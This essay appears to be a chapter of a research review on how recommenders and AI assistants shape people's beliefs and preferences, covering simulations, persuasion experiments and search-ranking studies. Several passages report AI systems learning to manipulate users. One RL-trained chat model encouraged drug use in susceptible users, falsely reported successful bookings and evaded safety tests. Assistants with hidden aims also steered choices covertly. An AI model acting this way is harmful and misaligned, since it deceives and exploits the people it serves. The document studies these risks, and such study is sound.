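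Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a Q-learning recommender that makes 30 recommendations to one user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time, and earns reward for clicks. One of the five user types, the "strong left" user, starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Drawing on studies in which people became more polarised after seeing opposing views on social media, Kasirzadeh and Evans made each recommended article from the opposing side increase the user's chance of clicking articles from their own side, up to 75%.

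The recommender learned to treat left-wing users in three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed them centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their political leaning. In the second quarter, it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. For the second half, it went back to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often than before. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped. Centrists, whom the recommender couldn't polarise, got what they already liked.

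This can increase total clicks. Showing the strong-left user seven right-wing articles instead of seven left-wing ones would lose about two clicks. But if those articles raised his chance of clicking from 40% to the 75% limit, the last 15 recommendations would bring in about five extra clicks.

This pattern, in which a system gives up clicks now to make a user more profitable later, would count as evidence for Stuart Russell's hypothesis. The recommender did the same to four types of user that weren't in its training, so it had learned a general strategy.

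However, the tampering strategy earned about as much as a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because retraining kept leading to tampering when a safer strategy would have earned almost the same total. But the crude alternative also polarises people a little by accident, since about a third of its random recommendations to a partisan user come from the opposing side, and it benefits from that later. A fairer comparison would be with a recommender that never shows opposing articles to partisans, or with one whose users can't change.

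The simulation is also very small. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that it can show that tampering is possible but is much less informative about how tampering would look on a real platform, where there are far more sources and users' opinions also change for reasons unrelated to the feed. They chose simple Q-learning because it provably converges on the best strategy, and the deep-learning versions that companies use might not find that strategy.

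### Bob and the optimisation horizon

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a simple example of this trade-off in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob starts out disliking them, so he rates the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each further one at +100. If the system stops showing them, he goes back to disliking them.

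If Bob rates each step as he feels at the time, the ratings add up to 100 × (H − 2) after H steps of influence, which is −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three. The *optimisation horizon* is how far into the future a system counts the consequences of its present action. A system with a horizon of one step will leave Bob alone, but one with any horizon above two will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, which the original Bob would never have wanted.

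A reinforcement learning recommender that adds up clicks gives a person's new preferences the same weight as their old ones, even if nobody decided it should, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment, regardless of how their preferences have changed.

A shorter horizon helps for two reasons. Some kinds of influence take many steps, and a system whose training covers only five steps can't learn a plan that needs fifty. Influence also tends to reduce reward at first, as it does with Bob, and a short horizon leaves no time to make up the loss. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return from the second to the first. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best the system could get without it, influencing the person is always optimal at a long enough horizon.

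But some influence increases the system's reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and makes people trust the recommendations less later. A system with a horizon of one step will choose clickbait because it doesn't count the later loss of trust. A longer horizon would make the system avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Shortening the horizon to protect Bob could therefore give everyone else more clickbait.

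A system's real horizon can also be hard to determine, as the unit tests showed. ByteDance's notification model adds up rewards over a period such as a day, which is long enough to learn that an annoying message at noon prevents a visit at night. That period is probably far too short to reward a change of taste that takes months, unless something outside the model, such as a long product test, rewards it.

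### Drift without an incentive

A system can also change people when it gains nothing from doing so. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interest in an item rises a little when she clicks on it and falls a little when she sees it and doesn't click. More interest makes the next click more likely, so small differences grow. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, a user's interest in an item she keeps seeing will drift arbitrarily far from where it began.

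A simulation then compared five recommenders, each showing a user five items at a time for 5,000 steps. The recommenders that knew her interests exactly drove those interests to extremes fastest. Two standard learning algorithms, which had to discover her interests from clicks, were slower. A recommender that picked items at random was slowest, but her interests still went to extremes eventually. It had no goal and predicted nothing, so an incentive can't explain the drift. In this model, the drift comes from how the user reacts to what she sees, and a more accurate recommender speeds up the drift by showing her more of what she already likes.

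Researchers at Facebook described a similar effect in 2021 and called it *preference amplification*. They assumed that users drift slightly towards recommended items that already suit them and away from those that don't. They found that even with this slight drift, a user's preferences never settle unless somebody intervenes. A slight taste for one category leads to more and more recommendations from it. The effect was strongest when the system nearly always showed the highest-scoring items and weaker when it chose more randomly.

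Randomness matters in other models too. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2024) examines an algorithm that wrongly assumes users' preferences are fixed, as many real ones do, while its recommendations shift them. Under some conditions, the algorithm still learned what the population liked. The more it relied on what it had already learned instead of trying new recommendations, the more it polarised users.

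These models differ, though, on where people end up. In Jiang and colleagues' model, each user moves towards their own extremes, while in the simulations in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), users become more alike as the system keeps recommending popular items. The models also make different assumptions about how people react to what they see. In Krueger and colleagues' news recommender, seeing a topic always makes a user like it more, whereas in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, seeing the other side's articles makes partisan users favour their own side more. A recommender that learned in that simulation to polarise left-wing users by showing them right-wing articles would, in Krueger and colleagues' model, turn them into readers of right-wing news.

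The results in all of these papers depend on assumptions about how people respond. Only experiments on people can show which response is most common, how large it is, and whether it levels off with repeated exposure, as one would expect after someone has read 40 articles about the same scandal.

### Chat assistants trained on approval

A chat assistant can get a good rating by being helpful or by getting the user to approve of something unhelpful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train a language model directly on its users' thumbs up or thumbs down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Language models, usually the same Llama model, played the users. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained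 the model on the ratings, then ran another batch.

They set up four situations, and the model learned something harmful in each:

- **Therapy-style conversations.** Simulated users said they were tempted by things like drugs or violence and gave good ratings for encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking a trip.** The booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to say that the booking had worked, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
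- **Advice on a risky choice.** Users were undecided about, say, trying smoking, and rated later messages more highly if they went ahead and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
- **Political questions.** The model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the question implied, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared after only a few rounds of training, and larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, developed it too.

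Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which most users gave sensible ratings and a minority rewarded such encouragement. The minority's background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice, because treating the two groups differently earned the highest score. The result held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so the model could use other cues.

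Such narrow targeting is hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original. Mixing safety examples into the training improved models' scores on these tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. Filtering out conversations that another AI model rated harmful worked somewhat better. In the booking case, the model stopped lying but still talked users out of their trips, which the filter was less likely to catch.

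The researchers also let a trained model write out private reasoning before it answered. That reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. This is limited evidence of why the model gave the advice, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produces its answer.

No real people took part in the study by Williams and colleagues, so what the model could exploit depended on how the simulated users' ratings were designed. Williams and colleagues argue that only a small share of real users would need to give similar ratings for the same problem to arise. They also cite a study with human participants by Wen and others, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people checking their factual answers and code.

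The experiment shows a model learning to win approval, which is different from learning to change what people want. In the therapy conversations, the users already wanted encouragement. The advice conversations come closer, since the model moved undecided users towards a choice, but nobody measured what those simulated users preferred afterwards. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long, so this is the clickbait kind of influence, which is rewarded at the shortest horizon. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, where a slower strategy like the one used on Bob might earn more reward, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't clearly increase. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect better ones to make manipulation more effective, but their experiment doesn't show whether that is true.

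More recent work relates this concern more closely to products. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback, and links a 2025 disclosure by OpenAI to the risk that this makes models sycophantic. It also examines the reverse threat, in which a user who can only rate answers tries to change what the model tells everyone else. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalised models but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves users' preferences towards its own objectives while appearing to serve their wishes. The paper argues that this could happen but does not measure it.

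### What is known of deployed systems

Companies use some of the methods that could lead a recommender to change people's preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook and other large platforms have begun to build reinforcement learning into their systems. Companies also retrain recommenders on data that earlier versions helped to produce. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that field studies conflict on whether people's interests narrow as a result. One study of film recommendations found that both the recommendations and what users watched became less varied over time, while several studies of online news found no such effect.

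The evidence that platforms can steer *clicks* is much stronger. *Performative Power* (2022) uses search advertising data in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per viewing, an increase of 21%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a randomised experiment, run through a browser extension, in which consistently ranking a search result lower cut traffic to the top result by as much as 66%. They estimate that Google could influence about 30% of a shopping site's traffic, assuming the site gets 80% of its search visitors from Google and usually appears near the top of the results.

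These figures measure how much a platform can influence its users at one moment. They don't show a lasting change in what people like, and they don't show that any deployed system has learned to give up clicks now to change its users later.

Facebook's researchers intervened in a live video recommender. They found users whom the system consistently showed a lot of borderline nudity, which the platform's rules allowed, and ranked those videos lower for them. The users saw less of it, and their overall engagement rose by 2%. If the system had skilfully shaped these people to maximise engagement, the intervention should have reduced it. The result fits better with a recommender that had overreacted to a few easy clicks, though Facebook reported only what the users did, not whether their tastes had changed.

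## How do framing, stored personal information and conversation change choices?

The context of a choice is everything around it except the facts about the options. Besides order, defaults, framing and stored personal facts, it includes the other options in the comparison, any score shown beside them, and the person's mood. Leaving out an option changes both the context and which facts the person has.

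An assistant often combines context and persuasion in the same sentence. If Ruth's assistant tells her "You'd finally get a sharp picture of your son", it is arguing for the camera phone, but the argument is strong because it draws on her stored remark about blurred photographs. To separate the two effects, an experiment must keep the argument fixed and change the context, or the reverse. Most experiments on chat assistants don't do this, so their headline figures usually combine both effects.

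### Predicted ratings as anchors

In the simplest case, a system can influence choices without conversation. Many recommender systems display a predicted rating, such as 4.5 stars, next to a film or product. Psychologists call such a number an *anchor* if it pulls people's own judgements towards it.

In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley and colleagues (2003) altered the predictions a recommender showed people and recorded the ratings they then gave. The ratings moved towards the displayed prediction, whether or not it was accurate. They worried about the recommender as well as its users, because ratings that echo its predictions may be less useful for making recommendations to other people. Someone who tricks the system into showing inflated scores might also benefit again when users add inflated ratings of their own.

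In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested whether a recommender system's predicted rating influences people even after they have seen what they are rating. In two laboratory experiments, people rated a television programme immediately after watching it, and the system's rating still shifted theirs. In a third experiment, the effect within individual participants was linear, so doubling the distortion in the prediction roughly doubled the shift. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the recommender was. That suggests they treated the number partly as information, since a purely numerical effect would not depend on where the number came from.

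It is less clear whether people enjoyed the programme more or only rated it differently. Viewers have to turn a feeling into a number, and the number on the screen is a convenient starting point. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, a later paper by the same group, partly supports the second explanation. Graphical displays biased ratings less than numerical ones, though none removed the bias, and some of the effect came from the prediction and the rating sharing a scale. But ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, a summary of a talk on this research, reports that recommendations also changed how much people would pay. Prices are in money and ratings are in stars, so people were doing more than copying a number.

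Anchored ratings then go back into the system as data. A simple formula, which assumes the linear effect that Adomavicius and colleagues found, shows how:

r = v + k(p − v)

Here v is the rating someone would give without seeing a prediction, p is the prediction on the screen, k is the strength of the anchor and r is the rating the system records. Suppose Ruth would give a crime drama 3 stars, the system predicts 4.5, and k is 0.2 (an invented figure). After seeing the prediction, she gives it 3.3. The prediction was wrong by 1.5 stars, but the system records an error of only 1.2, so it looks more accurate than it is. The recorded rating also slightly overstates how much she likes crime dramas, so the system's prediction for the next one will probably be too high as well.

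If the system repeatedly asked Ruth to rate the same programme, each time using her latest answer as its prediction, the error would shrink to a fifth of its size each time and soon vanish. Anchoring alone therefore does not produce the runaway drift of some feedback models. But people seldom rate a programme twice, so the 3.3 stays in Ruth's history and affects what the system recommends to people like her. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* describes this as contamination of the system's inputs, which lowers the quality of later recommendations. One remedy it explores is an algorithm that adjusts the ratings afterwards. With the formula above, a company could recover Ruth's 3 stars exactly if it had recorded the prediction she saw and knew how strongly it affected her.

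### Comparison sets, framing and mood

A system can also change how an option looks by adding another one. Suppose Ruth is comparing the repairable phone with the more expensive camera phone. A shop adds a third phone, which costs slightly more than the camera phone and takes worse pictures. Nobody has a reason to buy it, but the camera phone is now clearly better than one of the alternatives. Marketing researchers call the third phone a *decoy*. *Consumer Decision Making and Configuration Systems*, a textbook chapter on software that helps people configure products, lists several effects of decoys, including a larger share for the target product (here, the camera phone) and faster, more confident decisions. It also warns that several decoys in one set can interfere with each other. A decoy works almost entirely through context, because the facts about the first two phones stay the same and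 nobody argues for either.

Evidence about framing by AI systems is harder to interpret. *The Illusion of Choice* (2026) tested assistants that look up documents before answering. The researchers planted misleading sources among the documents and instructed the assistants to reframe whatever they retrieved. The accuracy of people's decisions fell by up to 50 percentage points, and the accuracy of AI agents deciding on someone's behalf fell by up to 28. Because the study combined misleading sources with reframing, these figures do not measure the effect of framing when the facts are right.

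Mood is the part of context with the weakest results. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) gave 360 people a three-minute chat with one of eight fundraising agents for a fictional wildlife charity. All eight agents asked for a donation, but they differed in whether they sounded optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Each person then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

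Donations did not differ reliably across the eight agents. The pessimistic agents raised slightly more than the optimistic ones, the opposite of what Genç and colleagues expected, but the difference was borderline, and the agent's attitude explained only about 1% of the variation in donations. People who talked to a pessimistic agent felt worse and found it less trustworthy and less competent. People who reported feeling better gave more, about €0.52 for each point on the mood scale. This fits poorly with the researchers' suggestion that gloomy language puts people in a bad mood, which makes them more compliant.

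### What the system knows about the person

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) made the clearest attempt to isolate the effect of personal information in *Annie, Are You Okay?*. They asked 240 Americans with some stock market experience to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, a task with no obviously correct answer. Participants saw real market data and a written case for and against buying each company, but not the companies' names.

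Participants then discussed the companies with GPT-5.4, a language model, and ranked them again. The researchers had assigned the model one of the six possible rankings in rotation, regardless of what the participant thought, and told it to present that ranking as its own judgement. The model followed the same six steps in every conversation, from stating its ranking, through defending each comparison, to summing up. It used only evidence that the participant could also see.

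The study varied two kinds of personalisation independently. With *style-based personalisation*, the model matched its style to the person's personality scores, for instance by using exclamation marks and emojis with extraverts. With *context-based personalisation*, it tied every reply to a fact about the person's life, such as their job, income, household or age, and appealed to their values. It might tell a cautious person that they would rather own something lasting than chase a quick profit.

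Context-based personalisation raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. Each of those figures combines people with and without style matching. The published totals also give the result for each group of 60:

| Changed their ranking | No personal facts | Personal facts used |
|---|---|---|
| Plain style | 26.7% | 55.0% |
| Matched style | 43.3% | 63.3% |

The model's argument seems to have persuaded many people by itself, since 26.7% changed their ranking when the model neither used personal facts nor matched their style. Some of them might have changed it anyway on a second look, and the experiment had no group that reranked without a conversation. Adding personal facts to the same argument roughly doubled the share, so in this experiment personal context mattered about as much as the argument itself. Matching the person's style was also associated with more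 changes, but this result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, so it is only weak evidence of an effect.

The 24-point rise may overstate the change in preference. Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to invest in each company. After the conversation, the gap between their ratings of the model's first and last choices had moved in the model's favour by 27.6 points with personal facts and 27.4 without them. Personal facts led more people to reorder the list without making them keener to invest in the model's first choice. This can happen when three options are about equally good, because a small change in preference is then enough to change their order.

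People noticed the tailoring, and their average rating of the model's influence on them rose from 4.46 to 5.20 on a seven-point scale. But the researchers detected no change in ratings of its trustworthiness, intelligence, likeability, correctness or answer quality, or in people's willingness to use it again. Recognising the influence did not stop it, as with Zaire, who knew why she was seeing baby advertisements. People who disagreed most with the model at the start moved furthest towards its ranking, even though they were less inclined to think it was right.

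Rahman and colleagues compare this pattern with two other studies. In Genç and colleagues' donation experiment, pessimistic agents got slightly more money, but people thought less of them. In Cheng and colleagues' study of sycophantic assistants, people became surer that they were right and less inclined to act constructively, yet they trusted and preferred the sycophantic assistant. People's opinion of the assistant fell in one of the three studies, rose in another and stayed the same in the third, so a company that tracks only user satisfaction could miss this kind of influence.

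The researchers assigned the investment ranking before the model had any information about the user, so her age and income could not have been the reasons for it. Mentioning them might still seem harmless, because a young person does have longer to wait for a risky stock to pay off. But the model used these details to support a ranking it would have defended to anyone. This closely matches Klenk's account of manipulation, in which the influencer is indifferent to whether a method reveals the person's real reasons.

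The experiment is a limited test of memory because participants had filled in a questionnaire minutes earlier. An assistant that builds up memories over several days may know more, get things wrong, or bring up facts that the person has forgotten sharing. The personal facts were also presented together, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of income, values and simply being addressed personally. No real money was at stake. In other studies, personalisation has often added little. Rahman and colleagues cite studies in which political messages written for a person's profile persuaded no better than generic ones. They also cite larger studies of conversations, in which a model's training, instructions and use of evidence mattered more than personalisation.

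### Assistants with hidden aims

The model in the stock experiment gained nothing from the rankings it defended, but an assistant that a shop or bank pays for may serve that business's interests. Several experiments have given assistants an aim that conflicts with the user's.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) came close to testing persuasion alone. Participants chose between two virtual index funds and earned more for choosing well (University of Bayreuth, 2026). One fund was always cheaper overall, though this was hard to see at first. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut it by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive also influenced choices, but significantly less. In one version, the researchers changed the context by presenting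 the chatbot as the bank's own and disclosing the bank's interest, but its influence was just as strong.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, talked to one of three versions of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The first version tried to help. The second had a hidden goal of steering them toward a particular harmful option, and the third had the same goal plus a list of established manipulation tactics.

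In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 12.8% with the helpful one. The gap was also large for purchases, at 61.4% and 28.3% in the results section but 62.3% and 35.8% in the abstract. Giving the manipulative assistant a list of tactics made little difference to how often people switched, which suggests that a capable model needs only the goal to manipulate people. More than three quarters of people in each group with a manipulative assistant still described it as helpful.

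Most of this was plain persuasion. All three versions, including the helpful one, had the participant's personality scores, so comparing them cannot show what personal information added. The manipulative versions were instructed to consider the person's vulnerabilities, but nobody tested the same hidden goal without that instruction. The trial also provides little evidence about participants' own preferences, because they judged options for an imaginary user whose request and budget the researchers had written.

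Advertising is a more ordinary hidden aim. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that inferred people's interests and personality from their messages, picked a product related to the topic, and worked it into the answer. The 179 participants used it for everyday tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and some saw answers with a "Sponsored" link in the corner.

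People rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it. Of the 119 people whose chatbot carried advertisements, 27 asked it about a product it had advertised, which shows some interest but not a purchase. Tang and colleagues otherwise measured opinions and how influenced people felt. The context was the inferred profile and the fit between product and topic, and the persuasion was a favourable mention. Because every advertisement was targeted, the study could not separate the effects of context and persuasion.

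### Placement and persuasion in a bookshop

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) separates the effect of where a product appears from the effect of what the assistant writes about it. In two experiments at Princeton, 2,012 regular readers of eBooks each picked one book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the displayed books to be "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

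Some people used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Others talked to one of five leading language models, which showed its suggestions in a row with the sponsored book first. In one chat group the descriptions were neutral, and in the rest the model was told to promote the sponsored books. Afterwards people said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of correct guesses, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

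| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chat made no reliable difference when the model only placed the books. Telling the model to persuade added 34.4 points. Position and the chat format had little effect in this experiment, and nearly all of the effect came from what the model wrote. The warning and labels may have helped slightly, but the 5.7-point drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Models that tried to hide their intent persuaded fewer people, though still far more than placement did.

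However, the models did change some of the context in which readers chose. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average and often linked the books to what the reader had said. They also attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly, which makes the alternatives look worse without removing any of them. They rarely made outright false claims. Warnings and flat descriptions were the tactics most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book, ahead of personalisation. Nearly every sponsored book got glowing praise, so the researchers could not tell how much the praise helped. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so the associations do not prove that any one tactic caused the choice.

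To see whether people valued what they had chosen, the researchers offered them a dollar instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of conviction, because people who had only gone along with the chatbot should have taken the money more often. But the sponsored books were a random selection of those that matched the reader's request, so they were presumably as good as the others on average. Readers whom the model steered from one suitable book to another might keep it just as often without being convinced of its value.

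The researchers then revealed which books they had sponsored and made the offer again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by 1.2 points in the search group, where the change was too small to be reliable. So some people valued a book less once they knew how they had come to choose it, but most of those who had kept theirs still wanted it. Like the studies by Rahman, Sabour and Tang and their colleagues, this one covered a single session. It shows that a chatbot can change which book someone picks, but it doesn't show whether that person then reads it or looks for another by the same author.

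## How does selecting what people see change what they believe and want?

In the bookshop experiment, putting sponsored books first barely changed what people chose. The readers could still look at the other books and judge for themselves. A system has more influence when it controls which facts reach a person.

### Selecting without lying

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much someone can gain by choosing what another person learns, even if every report is honest. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict, but the same numbers apply to a shop that wants a customer to buy.

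Suppose a phone has a 30% chance of being good, and Ruth will buy it only if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be good. If the shop's adviser tells her nothing, she never buys. If it tells her whether each phone is good, she buys only the good ones, which are 30% of the total. An adviser that earns money from every sale can earn more by choosing a test that all good phones and three in seven bad phones pass, then recommending every phone that passes.

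Out of 100 phones, all 30 good ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 bad ones. The adviser recommends 60 phones, and half of them are good:

P(good | recommended) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

Each recommendation leaves Ruth exactly at her threshold, where, by assumption, she buys. So she buys 60% of the phones, although she knows 70% are bad.

The adviser can't sell more than 60% of the phones. If Ruth reasons correctly, her beliefs after hearing from the adviser must average out to her starting belief. Here she puts the chance that a phone is good at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the other 40%, which averages 0.3. The highest share of phones the adviser can sell is therefore her starting belief divided by her threshold for buying, or 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. If only 10% of phones were good, it could sell at most 20%.

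Ruth gains nothing from this advice if buying a good phone and refusing a bad one count equally as correct decisions. With no advice, she refuses every phone and is right 70 times out of 100. With advice, she buys 30 good phones and refuses 40 bad ones, so she is again right 70 times.

All of this assumes that Ruth knows the rule, including how often bad phones pass. In his review of the theory, Kamenica (2019) says the people in it understand how the information is generated. The theory also assumes that the adviser commits to the test in advance and can't hide an unfavorable result.

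Few people know the rule that their feed or assistant follows. If Ruth wrongly thinks that only good phones pass the test, every recommendation makes her certain that the phone is good, and the 60% limit no longer applies. The adviser can switch to a test that every phone passes and sell her all 100, while truthfully telling her that each one passed. But if she suspects that everything passes, she will ignore the recommendations and never buy, even from an adviser that recommends only good phones. The adviser's power then depends on how much she overtrusts the rule.

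In this model, Ruth's beliefs change, but what she wants stays the same. Selection can change what people want only if it also has some other effect, such as getting them used to a kind of content or changing which issues they care about.

### Ranking, omission and summaries

Most people look only at the top of a ranked list, even though every item remains available. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, cite a study of search clicks in which the first three results received 62.3% of clicks and the first page 88.6%. Moving a result to the second page therefore has almost the same effect as removing it.

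*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* points out that most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and that the top result nearly always has the right answer. People therefore have good reason to trust it for these searches, but they then assume it is equally reliable for questions like which brand of guitar is best.

Omissions are harder to notice. Ruth can't tell whether the town council has done little or her feed has left out stories about it unless she knows how the feed chooses its stories.

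Summarising involves choosing which sources to use, which points to take from each, and how much space to give each point. *First Impressions* (2026), a paper on AI summaries in online shopping, cites evidence that people who see a summary are less likely to click on the links that follow, which makes them less likely to check it. The paper also describes research by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries led people to see polarised social media threads as balanced. A summary could do this by giving each side one accurate sentence without showing how many people were on each side or how angry they were.

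### Experiments on search rankings

The best-known experiments on ranking come from a 2015 paper by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to the US Senate. They asked Americans to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates in Australia's 2010 election. Most participants knew almost nothing about either candidate. They read short biographies and said how they would vote, then used a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes and said again how they would vote. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, and only the order differed. Some people saw pages favouring Gillard first, others saw pages favouring Abbott first, and the rest saw a neutral order.

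The largest of these experiments had 2,100 participants, 1,400 of whom saw a biased ranking. Before searching, 701 of them preferred the candidate their ranking would favour. Afterwards 961 did, a gain of 260. The paper reports this as a 37.1% increase, because 260 is 37.1% of 701. As a share of everyone who saw a biased ranking, support rose about 19 percentage points, from 50% to 69%, which is still a large effect for a few minutes of reading.

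Order mattered far more to these voters than to the bookshop's customers. One likely reason is that the customers could judge a book from its description, whereas the voters knew little about the candidates beyond a short biography, and the order affected which pages they read.

The effect was much smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment during India's 2014 election with 2,150 undecided voters who were very familiar with the three main candidates. The number choosing the favoured candidate rose from 728 to 805, an increase of 10.6%, or 3.6 percentage points. The paper also gives a figure of 19.8%, but this makes the effect look bigger because it leaves out 56 people who moved in the opposite direction.

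*The Multiple Platforms Effect* reports that biased results can easily shift the preferences of between 20% and 80% of undecided voters. But the 80% comes from one subgroup of the American sample, moderate Republicans, and is again the percentage increase in the candidate's supporters, not the share of voters who shifted. The main Indian result is below 20% even on that measure.

In the large American experiment, only 8.6% of participants showed any awareness of the bias, which the researchers had disguised by putting a page for the other candidate in third place. These participants moved slightly further towards the favoured candidate than the others did. Epstein and Robertson suggest that they may have taken the ranking as evidence that the candidate was better. The researchers probably missed some people who noticed the bias, because they asked only whether anything about the rankings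 had bothered participants.

These were also single sessions and, except in India, took place without the campaigning and conversation that surround a real vote. Epstein and Robertson accept that the effect might be temporary, but speculate that repeated exposure would make it stronger and more stable. A later paper, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, reports shifts that grew over several exposures to similarly biased content. Much of this evidence comes from a single research group, which describes its paper on multiple platforms as the thirteenth in a series.

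That group has replicated the basic result. Epstein and colleagues found a relative increase of 39.0% in an experiment using the 2015 British election. A warning that the ranking was biased reduced this to 22.1%, and adding a label to each result reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating results for the two candidates eliminated it. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) reports similar experiments, run in 2016, with people who had no strong opinion on artificial intelligence, fracking or whether people are born gay. The number of people holding the favoured view rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% respectively. On artificial intelligence, it rose from 124 to 155 of 246 people after searching.

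People who have already made up their minds respond differently to biased rankings. In *Navigating the Thin Line*, Cau and Tintarev (2024) gave 257 people with strong views on atheism, intellectual property or school uniforms search results ranked against their own side. Participants who saw the more biased rankings read more opposing material, but 19% of all participants did not click on any result. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) found that the level of bias in the results did not affect how people's attitudes changed. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) cites research linking strong prior attitudes to little engagement with other views and little change of mind. Ranking probably has the most influence on questions that people have barely considered, such as many purchases and local elections.

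### AI answers above the results

Search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the links. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* tested an early version of this by adding an answer box to biased search results. Votes for the favoured candidate rose by 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw the box clicked on about a fifth fewer results but ended up with much the same opinions as those who didn't, perhaps because the biased ranking had already caused most of the shift.

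Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested AI summaries on 2,004 people. Participants saw a mock search results page on one of several debated health topics, with a summary that stressed benefits, a summary that stressed harms, or no summary. Seeing a summary shifted people's attitudes towards its position by about a quarter of a standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary.

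Summaries about harms also reduced people's intention to act and their support for related policies by a little over 0.2 SD. Summaries about benefits had no reliable effect on either. Xu and colleagues report that summaries changed all three outcomes. This is true in their combined tests, but most of the effect on intentions and policy support came from the harm summaries.

Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes but had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. The benefit summaries had more effect on people who trusted AI and less on people who knew the topic well. The finding about trust fits the phone example, in which a buyer who overrates the adviser is easier to sell to.

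The comparison group saw no summary, so the experiment measures the effect of adding a one-sided text. To isolate the effect of omission, researchers would need to compare that text with a balanced summary of the same length. The study also used mock pages and measured attitudes only once.

### Reinforcing spirals

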